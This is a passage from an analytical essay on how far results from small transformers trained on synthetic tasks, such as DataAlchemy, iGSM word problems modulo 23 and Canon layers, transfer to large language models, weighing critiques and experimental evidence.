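Here B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The bound is only an upper limit on the loss, and once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least B, so any result is possible. Δ is 1 when the test uses a new pair of operations or a new length. It is also 1 when an addition model trained on sums of up to 40 digits is tested on 100-digit sums, yet some of those models succeeded. The theorem is therefore compatible with the failures in DataAlchemy but does not predict them.

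### Could three pairs teach composition?

The training data may not have shown the model what to do. Because F2 followed by F2 was held out, every training example that began with F2 continued with F1. The data therefore fit "apply the second operation named" and "after F2, apply F1" equally well. Kassner and colleagues' first dataset, which used random relations, left a similar gap.

The three pairs in the training set also amount to only two different overall transformations. Applying F1 twice moves each letter 26 places, which returns the original string, and F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues did add a third operation whose order matters, and the complete response was still right less than 10% of the time on held-out pairs, but the model was again trained on at most three pairs. By contrast, Pruthi and colleagues' models, which also wrote out intermediate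 results, were almost perfect on new sequences of random letter substitutions. The variety of training sequences is a likely reason for the difference, although the experiments differ in other ways. Repeating DataAlchemy with ten or twenty operations would test this directly.

The model quickly generalized to the missing pair after further training on data that contained about 15 examples of it per 100,000. In a dataset of all four-letter strings, that would be about 70 examples, far too few for the model to have memorized the answers for the remaining strings. The model had probably already learned both operations and lacked only evidence that it could combine them freely. Zhao and colleagues instead call such training a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases.

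### Objections and larger models

Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, argues that the DataAlchemy experiment cannot support a conclusion about reasoning models. He puts the model at about 600,000 weights and doubts that its results would carry over to models with billions. He also argues that reasoning models depend on human language, especially on words like "wait" that mark a change of direction. Each DataAlchemy problem has one fixed sequence of steps, so a model has no reason to change direction. Goedecke calls this computation and reserves "reasoning" for tasks that require choosing between approaches. Finally, he points out that people also do worse outside their field, so a model that does worse outside its training data may still be reasoning as people do.

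Size alone does not seem to explain the failure. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights from scratch and found similar behavior across that range. They also fine-tuned the pretrained models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Both scored 100% on the pairs used in fine-tuning, but on a new pair LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%.

Still, the pretrained models could not use most of what they had learned in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, their answers were random because pretraining had not taught them what "F1" and "F2" meant. They then learned these names from about three million examples (24,000 steps of 128), all in the same narrow format. A more informative test would explain both operations in English and ask an unmodified model to apply them in a new order. The experiment is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning can teach even a large model a narrow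 procedure, but we can infer little from it about how that model reasons in ordinary use.

Goedecke's point about choice is also convincing, at least against the broader conclusion. Much of what reasoning models do is try an approach, detect that it fails and start again, and DataAlchemy measures none of this. The comparison with people matters less, because it affects whether the word "mirage" is fair but not whether the models fail.

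Later results make the broad claim hard to maintain. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. The proofs could not have been in the training data, and a proof is correct only if each step follows from what came before, so text that merely resembled reasoning would not have been enough. Even if the proofs only combine familiar kinds of step, new combinations of familiar steps are exactly what the DataAlchemy models could not produce. And if any success counts as proof that a problem was close to the training data, no result could contradict the claim. The claim is also hard to test because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, nobody outside the companies can measure how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data. The narrower claim that practicing a few fixed patterns of written steps does not teach a model to recombine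 them still stands.

### Word problems modulo 23

Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu (2024) made more specific claims with iGSM, a generator of synthetic school math problems. In one problem, each Dance Studio has 17 School Daypacks, each Film Studio has 13 Messenger Backpacks, and the number of Film Studios at Central High is the sum of these two numbers. The problem continues with more such sentences and ends with a question. The solution computes one quantity per step, with all arithmetic modulo 23, so 17+13=7.

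They trained a modified GPT-2 from scratch on such problems and reported 99% accuracy on new ones. It also solved problems with 21 operations, although it had trained only on problems with up to 15. It usually found the shortest solution, without computing quantities it did not need. Probes of its internal states suggested that it had worked out which quantities it would need before writing the first step. Even before the model had read the question, the probes could detect from those states which quantities depended on which.

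The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to nearly all of this in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024). He describes the problems as gibberish that follows a single sentence template. Real word problems require common sense, such as knowing that a farmer who sells milk then has less milk and more money. In iGSM's modular arithmetic, seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies in total. There are also only 529 possible cases each of addition, subtraction and multiplication, so he thinks the model probably saw each case many times. He would have chosen small, plausible values first and then written sentences to fit them, which would have kept the numbers small without modular arithmetic.

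The iGSM paper and Davis measure diversity differently. The iGSM paper counts at least 7 billion solution structures for problems with 15 operations, ignoring the wording and the numbers. Davis replies that this is a small number for 15 steps, equivalent to about 3.9 choices per step. (The 15th root of 7 billion is about 4.5, but this doesn't affect his argument.) He compares it with the more than 10⁵⁰ meaningful English sentences of 15 words. But that figure includes differences in wording, which the iGSM count deliberately excludes. With 7 billion structures, the model is unlikely to have stored every solution, but this isn't evidence that it could handle varied language.

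Davis accepts the finding about shortest solutions and calls it rather interesting. He thinks the finding about needed quantities adds nothing, because a model could not reliably skip unnecessary steps without first working out the whole solution. But the model could work backwards from the question before each step and check only whether the next quantity is needed, so the probes do provide some extra information. However, as Darade and Thorat's experiment showed, finding a value with a probe does not establish that the model uses it.

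The iGSM paper presents knowing all the dependencies as a skill that the training data did not require. Davis replies that the model was learning to predict the next token, and that knowing the dependencies probably helps with that. His explanation is plausible because the quantities can be computed one after another, so if one depends on a second, no later sentence can make the second depend on the first. A model that keeps track of dependencies can therefore rule out some continuations of the problem's text. Neither side tested this explanation, but one could do so by training a model on the same data and computing the loss only on the solution.

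Davis anticipates the reply that iGSM is an idealized setting, like a frictionless plane in physics, and was never meant to resemble real problems. He answers that a set of equations modulo 23 would then do the same job, so there would be no reason to use word problems. He says he would not have written his long critique if the paper had been presented as a study of such equations. He grants that if this small transformer can do something, a large language model might be able to do it too, but he rejects the inference from this possibility to how language models actually solve word problems. His objection seems right, because the paper's evidence came from a model that was never trained on ordinary sentences.

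### Canon layers at 8 billion weights

A result from an artificial setting is more convincing if it predicts what happens in ordinary training. Allen-Zhu, who co-wrote the iGSM paper, tested several such predictions about language model design.

A Canon layer gives a transformer a direct link between neighboring positions, in addition to attention. It takes the vector hₜ at position t and adds a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

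h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

Each w is a list of learned numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later another A. To predict that B comes next, the model has to connect the first A with the B that followed it. A Canon layer can pass information about the first A directly to B's position, so attention at the second A only has to find that position.

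Canon layers improved models with fewer than 100 million weights that were trained on generated tasks. A first test on ordinary text, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, showed no clear gain. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, spending roughly $100,000 on each of the largest. Some of the 64 were transformers and others were linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory.

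| Prediction from small models | Result on ordinary text |
|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | Confirmed in all eight matched pairs |
| With Canon layers, transformers handle longer inputs better if only a quarter of each attention head uses positional encoding | Consistent, but not tested separately |
| Linear models that mix neighboring tokens least gain most from Canon layers | Mostly confirmed |
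| With Canon layers, the simplest linear model matches a more elaborate one | Confirmed, to within 0.3 points on the average of 13 tests |
| Linear models are worse than transformers at retrieving information from the input | Confirmed |
| Linear models learn to connect several facts more slowly than transformers | Undecided, because almost every model stayed near chance |

At every combination of model size and training length, the worst transformer run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on the average of 13 standard tests. With 8 billion weights, the model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on about 28% fewer tokens. A weak baseline probably doesn't explain the gain, since Allen-Zhu's ordinary model scored 2.5 points higher than a comparable model Nvidia trained on the same data.

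These results call for caution because Allen-Zhu was testing his own predictions, and he varied the learning rate between runs but not the seed. The transformers with Canon layers also used less positional encoding, so the comparison does not isolate either change. The predictions are closely related, so together they count for less than independent ones would. There is good evidence that experiments on small models can show which designs will work better, at least for this family of designs. The evidence is much weaker for other kinds of prediction, and the small-model experiments had not predicted how large the saving would be.

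When a small-model result does not appear in a larger model, the larger test may not have been sensitive enough. In the first larger-scale test of Canon layers, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the gain was generally smaller than the variation between seeds. It became clear only with at least ten times as many tokens and better data, and Allen-Zhu cannot say which of the two made the difference.

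### An 8-billion-weight model that cannot follow one link

The undecided prediction concerns two-hop questions. In Allen-Zhu's version, three sentences give three people's birth years. Three more each say that a new person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must then give the birth year of one of the new people, and guessing among the three stated years is right 33.3% of the time.

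Almost all the models, including some with 8 billion weights, stayed within about five points of guessing. The exceptions were the 8-billion-weight transformers, which scored about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu placed 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences. Yet a small transformer with Canon layers, trained on a synthetic task that requires following several links, quickly became almost perfect at it. Even if a small model can learn a skill from practice, a much larger model may not learn it from web text.

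This finding was tested only on models that had finished pretraining but had no further training to follow instructions or reason, and that had to answer within ten tokens without seeing a solved example. A model that first writes down whose birth year it needs would only have to look up two stated facts in turn. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples early in pretraining that require following links, which seems sensible, but none of the 64 runs tested this.

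### Adding controlled data to ordinary training

Other researchers have added generated data to ordinary training and measured what changed. This tests the connection between small models and language models more directly, because the experimenter controls the added data even if the rest of the training data is unknown.

Some of the benefits extend to natural language, code and mathematics. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models on the output of simple programs, such as balanced brackets or sorted lists, before ordinary pretraining. This data made up only 0.1–0.3% of the total. Models with up to 1.3 billion weights then reached the same loss with 55% of the usual data for natural language, 67% for code and 86% for informal mathematics. The benefit cannot have come from the token vectors learned in the first stage, because the researchers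 replaced them with random ones before ordinary pretraining.

In smaller tests, pretraining two-layer transformers on brackets raised their accuracy at retrieving one of 30 stored values from 10% to 98%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols in the best pretraining data for each task, so it depended on the order of the symbols and not on how often each occurred. Transferring only the attention layers sometimes worked much better than transferring the whole network, which suggests that these layers had learned something general while others had learned details that interfered with the new task. The experiments show that training on rules without any meaning can prepare a network for text, but not that a language model trained only on text uses the same procedures.

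Other gains are limited to cases close to what the model practiced. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts that define endings for invented words. In one prompt, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt gives zud-or-um as the form for "big one zud", and the model must produce the form for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives wug-or-nak, while copying the endings from the closest example gives wug-or-um. Of 17 pretrained models, six clearly favored the copied answer and eight clearly favored the correct one.

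They then continued pretraining SmolLM2-1.7B, which had favored copying, with 3% of the text replaced by generated documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions about combinations. The model went from almost never writing the correct word to almost always doing so. Ordinary passages that define a term and then use it had no such effect, so the model seems to have needed training on answering from definitions. Similar training did not reliably improve larger models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, on other tasks that involve combining parts.

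A second kind of practice had the reverse effect. The exercises were rewritten from real documents and required the model to answer a question using a definition in the text. Accuracy at sorting texts into categories with made-up names rose by 17.6 points on one dataset, 17.2 on another and 3.7 on a third, but performance on the word-ending task did not change. Both tasks require a model to follow definitions in the prompt, and a person might well regard them as the same skill.

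### When generated data helps with real questions

Real facts can make it harder for a model to learn from examples, because few other facts usually follow from each one. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) found that a set of questions based on Wikipedia had only about one two-step fact for every two simple facts. They generated more, which raised the ratio to 8 two-step facts per simple fact for comparisons and 6.25 for chains of facts, and trained a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch. On facts that the model had never combined in training, the best run got 96% of comparisons right, such as whether two places are in the same country, but only 7% of chains.

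Wang and colleagues found the same split with invented entities, so it does not depend on the facts being artificial. But the text was still very simple, with each fact written as a short triple such as "Louvre Museum, country, France". With full paragraphs instead of triples, the gains on new comparisons were much smaller. The comparison score is also less impressive than it looks, since these questions have two possible answers and the model scored 59% without the extra data.

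Pretrained models can gain more from invented facts, depending on the training method. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained several pretrained models on logic puzzles, generated arithmetic problems and template questions about fictional worlds, such as "Who is the nephew of a friend of someone who likes birdwatching?" They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own steps and is rewarded for a correct final answer. The models improved on five sets of realistic questions that require several facts, although the training data contained no real facts.

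For the arithmetic problems, the researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given solution token by token. The scores for HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions about Wikipedia, measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and training | Generated arithmetic | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, no further training | 2.4% | 0.36 |
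| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.4% | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no further training | 13.5% | 0.59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.4% | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 0.67 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the smaller model a better score on the generated problems but a worse one on real questions. Success on a synthetic task is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has learned that transfers to other tasks. The training method also matters, and most small models in this field learn by reproducing given answers.

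Part of the gain may have come from formatting. Kabra and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only for putting the answer in the required format. They report that this did not help the Qwen3 models, but Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 to 0.64 on HotpotQA, with a standard error of 0.02 on each figure. Much of its rise to 0.67 could therefore be due to formatting. The result for Qwen3-0.6B is more convincing, since the format reward raised its score only from 0.36 to 0.38.

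The study also counts against the strongest version of Davis's objection, that problems built from templates are irrelevant to language models. Its arithmetic problems came from a generator that, like iGSM, builds a random network of quantities and turns it into sentences with templates, and training on them improved models' answers to real questions. But those models had already learned language from ordinary text, so the result doesn't show that a model trained only on templates works the same way they do.

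### The premises of the inference

An argument from a small model to a language model depends on at least five premises:

1. The small model reliably has the property in question, across seeds and after enough training.
2. A particular feature of its data, design or training method causes the property.
3. The language model shares that feature.
4. Nothing else about the language model cancels the effect, such as related tasks in its training text or the ability to write out steps.
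5. The small task measures the same skill that the conclusion is about.

Researchers can establish the first two premises well with small models, because they can change one feature at a time and retrain. These experiments cannot establish the third and fourth premises, which are about the language model. The fifth is partly a matter of definition, so Goedecke and Zhao et al. could agree on every DataAlchemy score and still disagree about whether the task involves reasoning.

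How much each premise matters depends on the claim:

| Type of claim | Example | What it needs beyond the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A language model could learn to plan the shortest solution | Enough suitable practice in its training |
| Impossibility | Written reasoning cannot go beyond familiar patterns | A proof that covers the language model, or failures across sizes, data and training methods |
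| Mechanism | A language model plans before it writes the first step | Tests inside the language model, including changes to its internal states |
| Frequency | Canon layers save about 30% of training tokens | Measurements on language models under realistic conditions |

The safest inference from a small transformer is that a larger one of the same design can, in principle, represent any procedure the small one has learned. Each layer adds its output to its input, so an extra layer can leave a vector unchanged by adding zero. Whether training will find that procedure is less certain, because it depends on how many relevant examples the training text contains.

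Impossibility claims need far more support, because a single success refutes them. A small model's failure could be due to its size, its data, its seed or its training method, and trying one more size tests only the first of these. Proofs avoid this problem but depend on their own assumptions. For instance, a limit on what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass does not apply to a model that writes hundreds of intermediate steps.

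Small models are most useful as a source of hypotheses about mechanisms. Even the order in which a model learns the parts of a task may not carry over. Yang and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B through its pretraining on ordinary text. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested word, such as "many", began to influence the model's answers more than the closest example did. Accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens. When they trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, the two changes happened at the same time, or accuracy rose first. Studying only the direct training would therefore have suggested the wrong order for ordinary pretraining.

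Claims about how often something happens depend most on details that small experiments leave out, such as how often the training text contains the task and which questions people ask. Measurements at several sizes can show whether an effect shrinks as models grow. In Allen-Zhu's runs on one trillion tokens, Canon layers saved about 25% of the tokens at 1.3 billion weights, 32% at 3 billion and 28% at 8 billion. The saving shows no sign of declining, but three sizes are too few to predict it for much larger models.
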